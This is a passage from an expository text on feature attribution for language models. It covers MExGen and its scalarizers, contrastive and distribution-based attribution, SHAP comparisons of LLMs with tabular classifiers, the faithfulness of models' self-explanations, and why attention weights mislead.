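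The probability of a refusal is 0.90 in both columns. Removing the sentence only made the model more likely to write "Application" than "Loan", presumably because the letter no longer contained the word "loan". The score of 0.347 is correct for the words "Loan refused", but an applicant would probably take it to mean that the sentence contributed to the refusal.

The method also needs more access than many providers give. An altered prompt can make a token from the original reply very unlikely, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues assume access to token probabilities for the entire vocabulary, not just for the few most likely tokens.

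### Comparing what the replies mean

When a provider returns only text, the analyst can have the model answer each altered prompt and measure how close the new reply is to the original. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried five measures of closeness. One converts each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings near each other, and compares the two embeddings. BERTScore matches the tokens of one reply with the most similar tokens of the other. BARTScore uses a second language model to calculate how probable the original reply is given the new one, and the SHAP software provides a closely related measure. The fifth uses a model trained to judge entailment, or whether one text follows from another.

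With such measures, "Application declined" can count as almost the same reply as "Loan refused". But the measures compare the whole reply, including parts that the analyst may not care about. In Monteiro Paes and colleagues' illustration of their method, a model asked where Beyoncé was born answers "She was born and raised in Houston". After they remove some words from the source text, the model answers "She was born in Houston". This answers the question just as well but scores only 0.4, compared with 1.0 for the original wording.

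Similarity scores can also be too high. "We can offer you the loan" and "We cannot offer you the loan" share nearly all their words, and an embedding may place them close together. Entailment is better suited to this case, but the result depends on the direction. Suppose the original reply is "We refuse the loan because of your card debts", and it becomes "We refuse the loan" after the analyst removes the sentence about the cards. The original entails the new reply, so a test in that direction shows little change, even though the reason is gone. The new reply does not entail the original. In an earlier version of their paper, Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested both directions and took the geometric mean of the two probabilities. With probabilities of 0.98 and 0.10, the mean is 0.31.

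All five measures miss changes in probability that don't alter the output text. If removing a sentence lowers the probability of a refusal from 0.9 to 0.6, a model that always picks the most likely token may still write the same refusal, in which case the sentence scores zero.

### MExGen

Monteiro Paes and colleagues built these scalarizers into their software, MExGen. It scores whole sentences first, splits the few with the highest scores into smaller parts, and then scores everything again. This gives more detail about the most important sentences without scoring every word.

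MExGen can calculate the scores in three ways. Leave-one-out removes one unit at a time and records the drop. L-SHAP is a version of the local Shapley method that also limits how many neighbours it removes together. C-LIME is a version of LIME that removes only a few units from each altered prompt and makes five or ten such prompts per unit, whereas LIME by default makes thousands in total.

The researchers tested MExGen on four models with 306 million to 20 billion parameters. The models summarized news articles from the XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail datasets and answered questions about short passages from the SQuAD dataset. Each test used 500 or 1,000 examples.

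The choice of scalarizer, the function that turns the output into a number, strongly affected which parts of the input ranked as important. For summaries by DistilBART, the smallest model, rankings based on log probability correlated at only 0.43 to 0.58 with rankings based on the generated text alone. The text-only rankings agreed better with each other, at 0.68 to 0.95. In the question-answering test, the corresponding ranges were 0.44 to 0.47 and 0.77 to 0.89. Two analysts using the same model, document and attribution method could therefore give noticeably different explanations if they chose different scalarizers.

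To compare MExGen with other methods, the researchers removed the parts of the text that each method ranked highest, up to 20% of the tokens, and measured how much the output changed. They summarized the result as an area under a curve, where a larger area means the method found parts with more influence on the output. The main competitor was PartitionSHAP, the SHAP software's standard method for text, which was given at least as many model calls as MExGen.

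| Model | Task | PartitionSHAP | Leave-one-out | L-SHAP | C-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBART | XSUM | 9.4 | 13.1 | 13.8 | 13.6 |
| DistilBART | CNN/Daily Mail | 9.7 | 13.2 | 14.7 | 13.5 |
| Flan-UL2 | XSUM | 13.7 | 16.7 | 17.4 | 17.2 |
| Flan-UL2 | CNN/Daily Mail | 33.2 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | XSUM | 20.2 | 22.1 | 22.2 | 22.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | CNN/Daily Mail | 22.1 | 26.1 | 26.3 | 26.4 |
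| Llama-3-8B | SQuAD | 38.5 | 54.9 | 57.0 | 56.4 |
| Flan-T5-Large | SQuAD | 58.8 | 60.2 | 61.1 | 62.7 |

MExGen did better in seven of the eight comparisons. Leave-one-out, which ignores combinations, came close to the two more elaborate methods, so much of the advantage may come from scoring sensible units of text. In a separate comparison, C-LIME did clearly better than ordinary LIME with the same units and the same number of calls, so keeping the altered prompts close to the original also helps.

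The areas come from deleting text and measuring the effect with a scalarizer, which is also how MExGen produces its scores. They show that MExGen predicts the effects of deletion well, but not whether deletion or that particular scalarizer is the right choice. Explanations generally did best when the researchers evaluated them with the same scalarizer that had produced them. Log probability did well whichever scalarizer they used for evaluation, so the researchers recommend it where it is available. BERTScore came closest to log probability among the text-only measures.

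The scalarizer also affected how MExGen compared with a model's own ranking of the text. The small model Granite-3.3 was asked to rank the parts of an XSUM article by their importance to its summary. Its ranking reached about half of C-LIME's area with log probability as the scalarizer (9.5 against 18.9) and about four fifths with BARTScore (12.4 against 15.4). The much larger DeepSeek-V3 almost matched C-LIME on CNN/Daily Mail (13.5 against 14.1).

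The researchers also showed explanations of ten XSUM summaries to 88 machine learning practitioners at a large technology company. When asked which explanation better showed how the model had produced the summary, 57% chose the one based on BERTScore and 35% the one based on log probability. When asked which they preferred, 64% chose BERTScore and 31% log probability. Participants also rated C-LIME above L-SHAP, although the two had performed almost identically in the automated tests. They did not significantly favour C-LIME over PartitionSHAP, although the results of those two methods had differed clearly in the same tests.

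Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that having only a model's text output may sometimes involve no loss. The survey can't establish that for faithfulness, because participants saw highlighted articles and not the model's computation. An explanation based on BERTScore may look more sensible without being more faithful, since it highlights passages that affect the summary's meaning rather than its exact wording.

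### Why this word and not another

An analyst can also explain each token of the reply separately, as PartitionSHAP does, instead of compressing the reply into one number. For a letter of fifteen sentences and a reply of 100 tokens, this produces 1,500 scores. Adding up each sentence's scores gives the same result as explaining the summed log probability, because Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the Shapley values. The analyst can instead explain one important token, such as "refused", but its probability also depends on how much probability the model gives to synonyms. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes this dependence as an important limitation of attribution for language models.

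Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, proposed explaining why a language model preferred one token to a particular alternative. Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 continues with "barking". Ordinary attribution usually gives the most credit to the word just before the prediction, which is not very informative. Asking why the model chose "barking" instead of "crying" can give a different answer from asking why it chose "barking" instead of "walking", and both answers are more specific than the ordinary attribution.

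The number to explain is now the difference between two log probabilities. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives every token $v$ in the vocabulary a raw score $z_v$, called a logit, and then sets $p(v)=e^{z_v}/\sum_u e^{z_u}$. The denominator is the same for every token, so it cancels:

$$\log p(w)-\log p(f)=z_w-z_f$$

Here $w$ is the chosen token and $f$ is the alternative. Other tokens, including synonyms of $w$, no longer affect the result. In the loan example, suppose that after the word "Loan" the model gives "refused" a probability of 0.5 and "approved" 0.1, with or without the sentence "I am asking for a loan of $8,000". The difference in log probabilities is 1.61 both times, so the sentence scores zero for "refused rather than approved", the contrast the applicant would want explained. The average log probability gave the same sentence a score of 0.347.

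*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) traces this difference back to the individual input tokens in GPT-2 and similar models. It tests the result on sentences where grammar determines which earlier word should matter, such as the noun that a reflexive pronoun refers to. This test assumes that the model relies on that word, which is plausible but is part of what an explanation should establish. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) applies the idea to language models' mistakes on realistic tests by comparing the wrong token with a suitable alternative. Subtracting one logit from the other removes computation shared by both tokens and unrelated to the mistake.

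The analyst has to make this comparison at the right place in the reply. If the letter begins "Unfortunately, we are", the model will almost certainly continue with "unable" and not "happy", and an attribution that includes the model's own words may assign most of the difference to "Unfortunately". The analyst should compare the options at the first word where a refusal and an approval diverge, but they may diverge gradually, in tone, before either states a decision. The alternative word also matters, because comparing "refused" with "declined" only tests a choice of style.

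A contrast can also concern the whole reply. IBM's *ICX360* (2025), a software toolkit, includes both MExGen and a method called CELL, which searches for small changes to the prompt that would change a chosen property of the reply. In the loan example, the property could be whether the reply is a refusal. The result resembles the counterfactual "if your income had been 3,000 dollars higher", except that the edit is to a letter instead of a row of data. The analyst still needs a way to measure the property in free text.

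### One prompt, many replies

A model that samples its tokens can answer the same letter differently each time, though the comparisons so far have treated the reply as fixed. In the loan example, the model refuses with probability 0.9 and approves with probability 0.1, whether or not the letter includes the sentence. An analyst who collected one reply to each version would still see different decisions 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). To find out whether a change in the prompt had an effect, the analyst has to compare the distributions of replies to the two versions.

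Computing these distributions exactly is out of the question. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>500</sup> possible replies of 100 tokens. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, therefore estimate them from samples. Their method, Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis, works as follows for each word of the prompt:

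1. Replace the word with a close neighbour. In their experiments GPT-4 suggested the replacements, for instance "high-ranking" for "senior".
2. Sample a number of replies to the original prompt and to the altered one. Their sample code uses 40 by default.
3. Turn every reply into an embedding, so that two phrasings of the same medical advice count as similar.
4. Calculate how far apart the two groups of replies are, and test whether chance could explain the gap.
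5. Repeat this for the word's other neighbours and average the results.

The measure of the gap is the energy distance. If $y_1,\dots,y_n$ are the embeddings of the original replies and $y'_1,\dots,y'_m$ those of the new ones, it is

$$E=\frac{2}{nm}\sum_{a,b}d(y_a,y'_b)-\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{a,b}d(y_a,y_b)-\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{a,b}d(y'_a,y'_b)$$

The first term measures how far replies in one group are from replies in the other. The remaining terms subtract the variation within each group, so that a model whose replies vary widely does not appear sensitive to every word.

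In this formula, $d$ must be a distance, which is large when two replies differ. The main text of the paper uses a similarity instead, which reverses the sign. Suppose the original replies are all the same refusal, the new replies are all the same approval, and the two have a similarity of 0.2. With similarities, the formula gives 2 × 0.2 − 1 − 1 = −1.6, so the most influential word would get the lowest score. With distances, defined as 1 minus the similarity, it gives 2 × 0.8 − 0 − 0 = +1.6. The code in the paper's appendix uses cosine distance, which gives the correct sign.

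With cosine distance, $E$ simplifies to the squared distance between the two groups' average embeddings if every embedding has length 1. Rauba and colleagues chose the energy distance partly because it can capture more than a difference in averages, but using cosine distance removes that advantage. If the average embedding stayed the same, $E$ could miss a change from replies that all hedge to an even mixture of clear approvals and clear refusals.

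Two finite samples of replies will differ somewhat even if the replacement word had no effect, so the distance between them needs a significance test. The test pools the two groups of replies, shuffles them, splits them into two new groups and recalculates the distance. It does this 500 times by default. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a distance at least as large as the original.

In one demonstration, using a contract between two companies, the most influential words included "agreement", "California" and "AI software", while "product" and "governed" had little influence. In another, using a patient's medical notes, none of the five highest-ranked words had a statistically significant effect, and Rauba and colleagues conclude that the model was stable. That conclusion is too strong, because a high p-value may only mean that there were too few samples, and averaging over neighbours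 can hide a real effect. For example, three replacements with p-values of 0.01, 0.60 and 0.80 have an average p-value of 0.47.

The scores also depend on how close the replacement word is to the original. Rauba and colleagues define sensitivity as the change in the replies divided by the size of the change in the word, but their algorithm does not divide by the size of that change. A word with no good synonym can therefore look more influential than a word with several. For a name such as "California", any replacement changes the facts of the case.

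In a comparison of seven models, the correlations between their word rankings ranged from −0.07 to 0.44. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which the paper cites as an example of higher agreement, had a correlation of only 0.14. The models may respond to different words, but noise could also produce low correlations. The correlation between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fluctuated with few sampled replies and stabilized only as the number of samples increased. Sampling enough replies takes a lot of computation. For a letter with 300 different words, three replacements for each word and 40 replies to each version, the model has to write about 36,000 replies.

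### Averaging over the words that could have been there

Log probabilities avoid most of this sampling, because the analyst measures the probability of one fixed reply. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* that log probabilities can still vary slightly between runs on graphics processors, even when the text is identical, because the order in which the hardware adds numbers affects the rounding. The researchers used stricter settings to prevent this.

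Their method compares the probability of the reply $r$ given the full prompt $p$ with its probability when the word in position $i$ is unknown:

$$A_i=\log\frac{P(r\mid p)}{\sum_{w}P(r\mid p_{i\to w})\,B(w)}$$

In the denominator, $p_{i\to w}$ is the prompt with token $w$ in position $i$, and $B(w)$ is the probability that $w$ appears there, given the rest of the prompt. The sum covers the whole vocabulary. The formula averages over complete prompts, giving more weight to the natural ones, instead of deleting the token and leaving a broken sentence.

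A language model doesn't give $B(w)$ directly, because it predicts each token only from the tokens before it. Shilpika and colleagues compute it with Bayes' rule. They multiply the probability of $w$ given the words before the gap by the probability of the words after the gap once $w$ fills it, then divide by the sum of these products over all candidates.

Suppose the letter says "I have never missed a payment", and the only words that fit in the third position are "never", "rarely" and "often", with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The probability of the model's refusal is 0.40 with "never", 0.50 with "rarely" and 0.80 with "often". The average is 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.46, so "never" scores log(0.40/0.46) = −0.14. The score is negative because this refusal is less likely with "never" than on average across the three words.

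A score near zero is harder to interpret because the average includes the original word. If the rest of the letter made "never" 99% likely and "often" 1% likely, the average would be 0.404 and the score only −0.01, even though replacing "never" with "often" would still double the probability of refusal. A word's score can't exceed $-\log B$ of that word, so a predictable word never gets a high positive score, however much the reply depends on it.

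Shilpika and colleagues tried the method on eight small models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, and seven short prompts. They compared it with five other attribution methods on six of the models, using four tests of faithfulness. They found that it did better or about as well in most cases.

One of their examples shows how such a score can lead to a direct test. They gave Llama-3.2-1B a text labelled "Passage" about the Cassini space probe and asked when the probe was launched. The reply contained the right year, 1997, but was garbled. The model had split "Passage" into two tokens, and the second, "age", had a negative score. The model's preferred token there was "entence", as in "Sentence". When the researchers changed the label to "Sentence", the model gave a coherent answer. It gave the same answer when they replaced only "age" with "entence", which made the label "Passentence".

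The calculation requires the model's probabilities and a great deal of computing. For a 300-token letter and a vocabulary of 100,000, the formula involves 30 million altered prompts. Shilpika and colleagues suggest including only the most probable replacements, which would greatly reduce the computing required.

Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, get a number from the whole distribution of answers without choosing one reply to explain. They study models that answer questions about pictures and sometimes ignore the picture, for example by calling a banana yellow when it visibly isn't. They first record the model's answer probabilities from the text alone, $p_{\text{text}}$. The value of a set $S$ of words and image regions is how much closer it brings the model to those probabilities:

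$$v(S)=\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{text}}\,\|\,p_\emptyset)-\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{text}}\,\|\,p_S)$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. $p_S$ is the model's distribution when it has only the parts in $S$, and $p_\emptyset$ is its distribution when it has none of them. Shapley values divide the total divergence among the parts, and the researchers combine these values into one score for how strongly the model relied on the text. Across nine models, 96% of the lowest-scoring tenth of answers were correct, compared with 15% of the highest-scoring tenth. The divergence is easy to calculate here because every question has a short list of possible answers.

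## Language models given a classifier's task

A lender can give a language model the row from the loan form instead of the letter, with one feature per line, and ask for one of two labels or the probability of one. This removes most of the difficulties with text, because the features have names and fixed places, an analyst can swap in another applicant's income and still have a normal row, and the output is a number. If the explanations still differ from those of an ordinary classifier, the cause is more likely to be the model than the format.

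The input still differs in one way, because a language model reads the column names and can use what it learned about income and debt from other texts. A classifier trained on the table doesn't use the meaning of the names, so renaming "annual income" to "f7" doesn't change its predictions.

### Four open models on financial data

AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, tested four open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on three tasks:

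| Question | Rows | Features | Share of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will this Polish company go bankrupt within a year? | 7,027 | 20 | 3.9% |
| Will this borrower repay the loan? | 79,206 | 21 | 80.3% |
| Will this Hong Kong finance worker's licence lapse within a month? | 23,001 | 15 | 2.1% |

The models were given no solved examples. Each prompt listed one row's feature names and values, and the model wrote its estimated probability as a number. The SHAP values therefore explain the number in the reply, which may differ from the probability the model gives to the word "yes".

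The researchers estimated SHAP values by adding the features one at a time in four random orders instead of every possible order. They filled in the missing values from five typical rows and explained 250 rows per task. Their formula gives 4 × 22 × 5 = 440 model calls for a loan application with 21 features, and about 1.32 million calls for the whole study. The actual number of calls may be nearly twice as high, because their description of the software implies about 42 steps per order instead of 22.

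Four orders is a small number. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* describes a confident credit refusal for which repeated SHAP runs on the same model produced top-three lists with no feature in common. Averaging over 250 rows removes some of this noise from AlMarri and colleagues' overall rankings.

They compared these rankings with those of LightGBM, a classifier that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Kendall's rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

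| Task | Average rank correlation with LightGBM | Range across the four models | Features with the same direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | 0.04 | −0.04 to 0.12 | 55% |
| Loan repayment | 0.15 | 0.00 to 0.28 | 60% |
| Licence | −0.19 | −0.35 to 0.03 | 58% |

Random guessing would get the direction right about half the time. AlMarri and colleagues conclude that language models classify very differently from LightGBM.

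Some of the gap has simpler causes. One is that the language models were not good at these tasks. The AUC, a standard measure of accuracy, is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen "yes" case higher than a randomly chosen "no" case. The four models averaged between 0.53 and 0.64, where guessing gets 0.5, and two of them fell below 0.5 on the licence task. A model that can barely tell the cases apart is unlikely to use the features the way an accurate one does.

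Overlapping features can also make models' feature rankings differ more than the information they use. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, ran a similar comparison on the loan data, where LightGBM had an AUC of 0.73 and three language models had 0.61 to 0.67. LightGBM relied most on the loan's sub-grade, such as B3, and gave little weight to its grade, B, while all three language models relied most on the grade. Since the sub-grade contains the grade, the models may have used much the same information. However, a higher interest rate lowered the language models' estimates of repayment and raised LightGBM's. The increase in LightGBM's estimate is surprising, but it may also come from overlap, if riskier sub-grades carry higher rates.

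Ordinary classifiers also disagree with each other about which features matter most. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained five classifiers on 24 datasets and compared their SHAP rankings only on rows where all five made the same prediction. LightGBM's rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.73 with those of XGBoost, another tree-based classifier, but only 0.42 with those of logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the features. A Spearman correlation of 0.42 corresponds to a Kendall correlation of roughly 0.28. Only the best language model on the loan task reached that level. However, unlike the language models, the logistic regression had learned from the same data as LightGBM.

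### What the models said about the features

AlMarri and colleagues also asked each model whether a given feature would have a positive, neutral or negative impact on the classification. They compared the answers with the correlation between the feature's values and its SHAP values, counting correlations between −0.1 and 0.1 as neutral. The three tasks had 47 numeric features, so the four models gave 188 answers. Of these, 69 (37%) matched the SHAP values, rising to 78 (41%) when the prompt also asked for a short explanation. Random guessing would match about a third. With explanations, the best model, Gemma-2-9B, matched on 27 of the 47 features and the worst, Qwen-2.5-7B, on 14.

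The wording of the question may have caused some of the mismatches. In the bankruptcy task, the "positive" class is going bankrupt. A model could call high profits "positive" because they are good for the company, even though they make bankruptcy less likely. Both mismatches that the researchers illustrate come from this task, and in both the model answered "positive" while the SHAP values showed a strongly negative effect. The researchers suspect that words in the feature names, such as "profit", influenced the answers, and they suggest repeating the test with neutral names. The models also answered about each feature in general, without seeing a row of data, so the test does not show whether they could explain a particular decision.

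Newer models did better when researchers asked about particular decisions. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, yes-or-no questions based on seven tabular datasets, such as whether an employee with a certain salary, commute and length of service would soon leave. Other models then predicted the first model's answer for a row that differed in at most two features. Seeing the first model's explanation eliminated 11% to 37% of their errors. But in 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predicting models were wrong after reading the explanation.

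### TabSHAP

In *TABSHAP*, Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi (2026) took the probabilities directly from the model instead of having it write a number. They fine-tuned (trained further) an 8-billion-parameter model on two tables, one with 14 features for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and one with 13 features for predicting whether a patient has heart disease. Each row becomes a string such as "age:50 workclass:private", and the model's next token is the answer. Since "Yes" and "yes" are different tokens with the same meaning, the method adds up the probabilities of all such variants for each class among the ten most likely tokens, then rescales the totals to sum to 1.

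To remove a feature, TabSHAP deletes its name and value together. It then measures how close the new class probabilities $P_S$ are to the original ones, $P_{\text{full}}$:

$$v(S)=1-\frac{\mathrm{JSD}(P_{\text{full}}\,\|\,P_S)}{\ln 2}$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It compares each distribution with the average of the two, $M$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

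Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for the full row and 0.6 without the person's occupation. The average of the two distributions is 0.75 and 0.25, the divergence is 0.063, and $v$ is 0.91. A feature's score is the average $v$ of the sampled subsets that contain it minus the average $v$ of those that don't. The method samples up to 800 subsets, out of 16,384 possible ones for the income table. It then shifts the scores so that the lowest is zero and rescales them to sum to 1.

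Chaudhary and colleagues prefer this measure to a simple change in probability because it covers the whole distribution. But both of their tests have only two classes, so the probability of "yes" already determines the whole distribution. The measure also discards the direction of the effect. A change from 0.9 to 0.6 gives the same $v$ as a change from 0.6 to 0.9, so an applicant could learn that occupation mattered but not whether it helped.

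To test faithfulness, they deleted features one by one, starting with the highest-ranked, and tracked the probability of the class the model had originally predicted. This probability fell faster with TabSHAP's ranking than with a random order or a ranking from XGBoost's SHAP values. They report the results as curves, without summary figures. The XGBoost ranking is a fairly easy baseline to beat because it explains a different model. Ordinary SHAP applied to the same language model would have been a harder test. The test also favors TabSHAP because it deletes features the same way TabSHAP does. Because the fine-tuning used complete rows, the model's answers to rows with half the fields missing may be partly arbitrary, as Hase and colleagues found for sentences with missing words.

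On the income data, TabSHAP's overall ranking of features for the language model had a Spearman correlation of about 0.65 with the ranking for XGBoost. Both models relied on capital gains and marital status, but the language model gave more weight to occupation and education, while XGBoost gave more to hours worked per week. Chaudhary and colleagues see this as the language model's preference for features with meaningful text. But Thackshanaramana found that XGBoost also relied heavily on occupation in the same dataset, while logistic regression gave more weight to years of education.

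The correlation of 0.65 lies between the averages that Thackshanaramana reports for XGBoost with two other tree-based methods, LightGBM (0.73) and random forests (0.61). The figures were calculated differently, so the comparison is only approximate. It suggests that a language model trained on a table may resemble XGBoost in how it uses the features about as much as another tree-based classifier does. If so, much of the gap in the financial study may be due to the lack of training on the data.

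### Rules for points on a plane

In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) tested a model's stated reasons on data simple enough to plot. They created 20 datasets of points on a plane, with classes arranged in patterns such as spirals, stripes and checkerboards. For each dataset, Claude Opus 4.6 received 160 labelled points and had to label 40 more without tools, explain its rule and write the rule as a short formula. The researchers then plotted the boundary that the formula implied and compared it with the true pattern.

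| Predictions match the data | Stated rule matches the data | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 6 |
| Yes | No | 4 |
| No | No | 10 |

In the first six datasets, the predictions and the rule broadly agreed, since both matched the data. In the next four they disagreed. In the other ten they may or may not have agreed, because the model may have made its wrong predictions by following a wrong rule. The model's predictions therefore departed from its stated rule in four to 14 datasets. Applying each formula to the 40 points and comparing the results with the model's labels would narrow this range, but Garnelo and Czarnecki used the formulas only to draw the boundaries.

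Asking for a formula may have caused some of the mismatches. In a separate experiment on the same patterns, the model labelled a grid of 400 points after seeing 60 examples. Its labels matched a nearest-neighbour classifier's, which copies the label of the closest example, 91.0% of the time. If the model does something similar, an accurate explanation would be that it went by the nearest examples, which is hard to express as a short formula in two coordinates.

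This resemblance did not extend to wider tables. On real datasets with up to 60 columns, the closest of 252 ordinary classifiers matched only 64.8% of the model's predictions. When the researchers spread the two-dimensional data over as many as 64 columns, the model's accuracy fell sharply, while that of eight ordinary methods stayed level or improved. The model could read wide tables, since it could find and copy an answer hidden in one of 60 columns. But the columns were numbered rather than named, so the model could not use any knowledge of what they meant. The financial study, by contrast, gave the model column names but no examples.

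### The case for the older methods

Christoph Molnar, who has written a textbook on interpretable machine learning, argues in *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* that a language model is just a classifier with a very large number of classes, one for each token. Once an analyst picks a token to explain, such as "No", methods like Shapley values, LIME and counterfactuals work as they do for other classifiers. They don't require knowledge of the model's internals, and Molnar thinks studying those internals has so far delivered little for users. He acknowledges that the methods need many model calls and give much rougher results when a provider doesn't return probabilities. Butler and colleagues take the same general approach to longer texts.

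For a table row with two possible labels, one token contains the whole decision, so the argument works well. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, show this for counterfactuals. They built small tables containing every combination of values for two to four features, such as 1,920 combinations of age and education, and had seven language models classify every row, so they could look up the smallest change that would reverse any answer. When asked to name that change, no model found it for more than 32% of the rows in any table, and the average was 15%.

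A simple fitted model can also recover what a language model relies on. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between options such as two apartments, using random weights for five attributes. The weights never appeared in the training text. A logistic regression fitted to the models' later choices produced weights that correlated at 0.84 and 0.87 with the intended ones. The weights the models reported correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the regression's weights. Training the models to make such reports raised the correlation to about 0.75. The regression had an advantage because it assumes a weighted sum, which the researchers had used to build the choices.

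These results support using the older methods to find out how a language model's answer depends on a few named features. They don't show how the model computes the answer, and they leave out the parts of the prompt that stay fixed during the analysis, such as the instruction, the feature names and the order of the lines. AlMarri and colleagues list sensitivity to order and phrasing as a limitation they did not measure.

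The methods are also easiest to apply when the model answers immediately. If it writes out reasoning first, the label depends on that text as well as on the row. An analyst who keeps the reasoning fixed while changing the income will miss any effect income has on the reasoning. Having the model write new reasoning for every altered row avoids this, but it takes far more computation and, if the model samples its tokens, adds random variation to the scores.

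## Why attention weights do not show which words mattered

The methods described so far run a language model many times on altered inputs. A single ordinary run produces many numbers, called attention weights, that appear to show how much the model used each word. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). In the attention step, a transformer moves information from one word to another.

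### How attention works

A transformer keeps a vector, which is a list of numbers, for every token in the text, and updates these vectors layer by layer. In each layer, the model multiplies the vector at every position by three tables of learned numbers. This gives each position a query, a key and a value. The model then updates a position in three steps:

1. It compares the position's query with the key at each available position, by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. It divides each total by the square root of the key's length, $d_k$, to get a score.
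2. The softmax function, which also turns logits into token probabilities, turns the scores into attention weights. The weights are positive and add up to 1.
3. The model multiplies the value at each position by that position's weight and adds up the results.

If $Q$, $K$ and $V$ contain the queries, keys and values of all positions, the whole calculation is

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

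When a model writes text, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Suppose the model has read the loan letter and is about to write either "refused" or "approved". In this simplified example, the last position draws on only two earlier ones, a comma and the word "missed". If their scores are 2.2 and 0, the weights are $e^{2.2}/(e^{2.2}+e^{0})=0.90$ for the comma and 0.10 for "missed".

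A table of attention weights can be mistaken for a finished explanation because it has one number per word and the numbers add up to 1, which makes them easy to read as shares of the credit. Producing it doesn't require removing words, choosing a scalarizer or making extra model calls. The weights also come from the model's own computation, so they seem certain to be faithful. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention might make models more interpretable. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Yu and colleagues, 2025) still describes pictures of attention weights as a direct view into a model's reasoning, though it adds that relying on the weights alone can mislead.

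### Large weights on small values

The weights say nothing about the values they multiply. Suppose the value at the comma pushes the model towards "refused" by 0.1, and the value at "missed" pushes it by 3.0:

| Token | Attention weight | Push from the value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| "missed" | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.30 |

"Missed" supplies 77% of the total push of 0.39, but a picture of the weights would highlight the comma nine times as strongly.

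In *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues found that BERT can give a symbol a large attention weight even when that symbol adds little to the attention head's output. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT gives very large weights to the symbol that separates two paragraphs, and that changing those weights hardly affected its predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia passages through the model and measured the length of each value vector after the head's final transformation. The separator's vectors were short, so they added little despite their large weights. The larger the weight on a separator, the shorter its vector tended to be (rank correlation −0.69). A head may attend to the separator in order to add almost nothing when there is nothing useful to collect.

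For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06. The lengths typically ranged from 0.78 to 1.22 times their average, so the gap in the loan example is wider than usual. Length is also an incomplete measure because a long vector may push the model towards a different word from the one the analyst wants to explain.

### Many heads, many layers

A transformer layer runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. The standard version of BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 tables of attention weights for every text. For a letter of 300 tokens, that is about 13 million weights. To get one number per word, an analyst has to pick a head or average over them, and averaging counts a head that contributes almost nothing as much as one that determines the answer.

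After the first layer, the weights no longer refer to individual words. The vector at "missed" also contains information from "never" and other nearby words, so a head in the tenth layer that attends to this position may be retrieving the word "missed", the combined meaning "never missed", or something from another part of the letter.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this mixing in BERT by calculating how much small changes in each input token affect each vector. The median share of influence on a vector that came from its own position's token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, some other token had more influence than the position's own at 30% of positions. Even in the last layer, though, a simple learned transformation could identify the original token from its vector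 at 93% of positions, choosing among the tokens in the same passage.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to follow the mixing back to the original words. Their method, attention rollout, averages the heads in each layer and then multiplies the layers' tables of weights together. It also allows for the fact that a transformer adds the result of attention to the vector already at the position. If $W$ is a layer's averaged table and $I$ stands for each position keeping its own vector, rollout uses

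$$A=0.5\,W+0.5\,I$$

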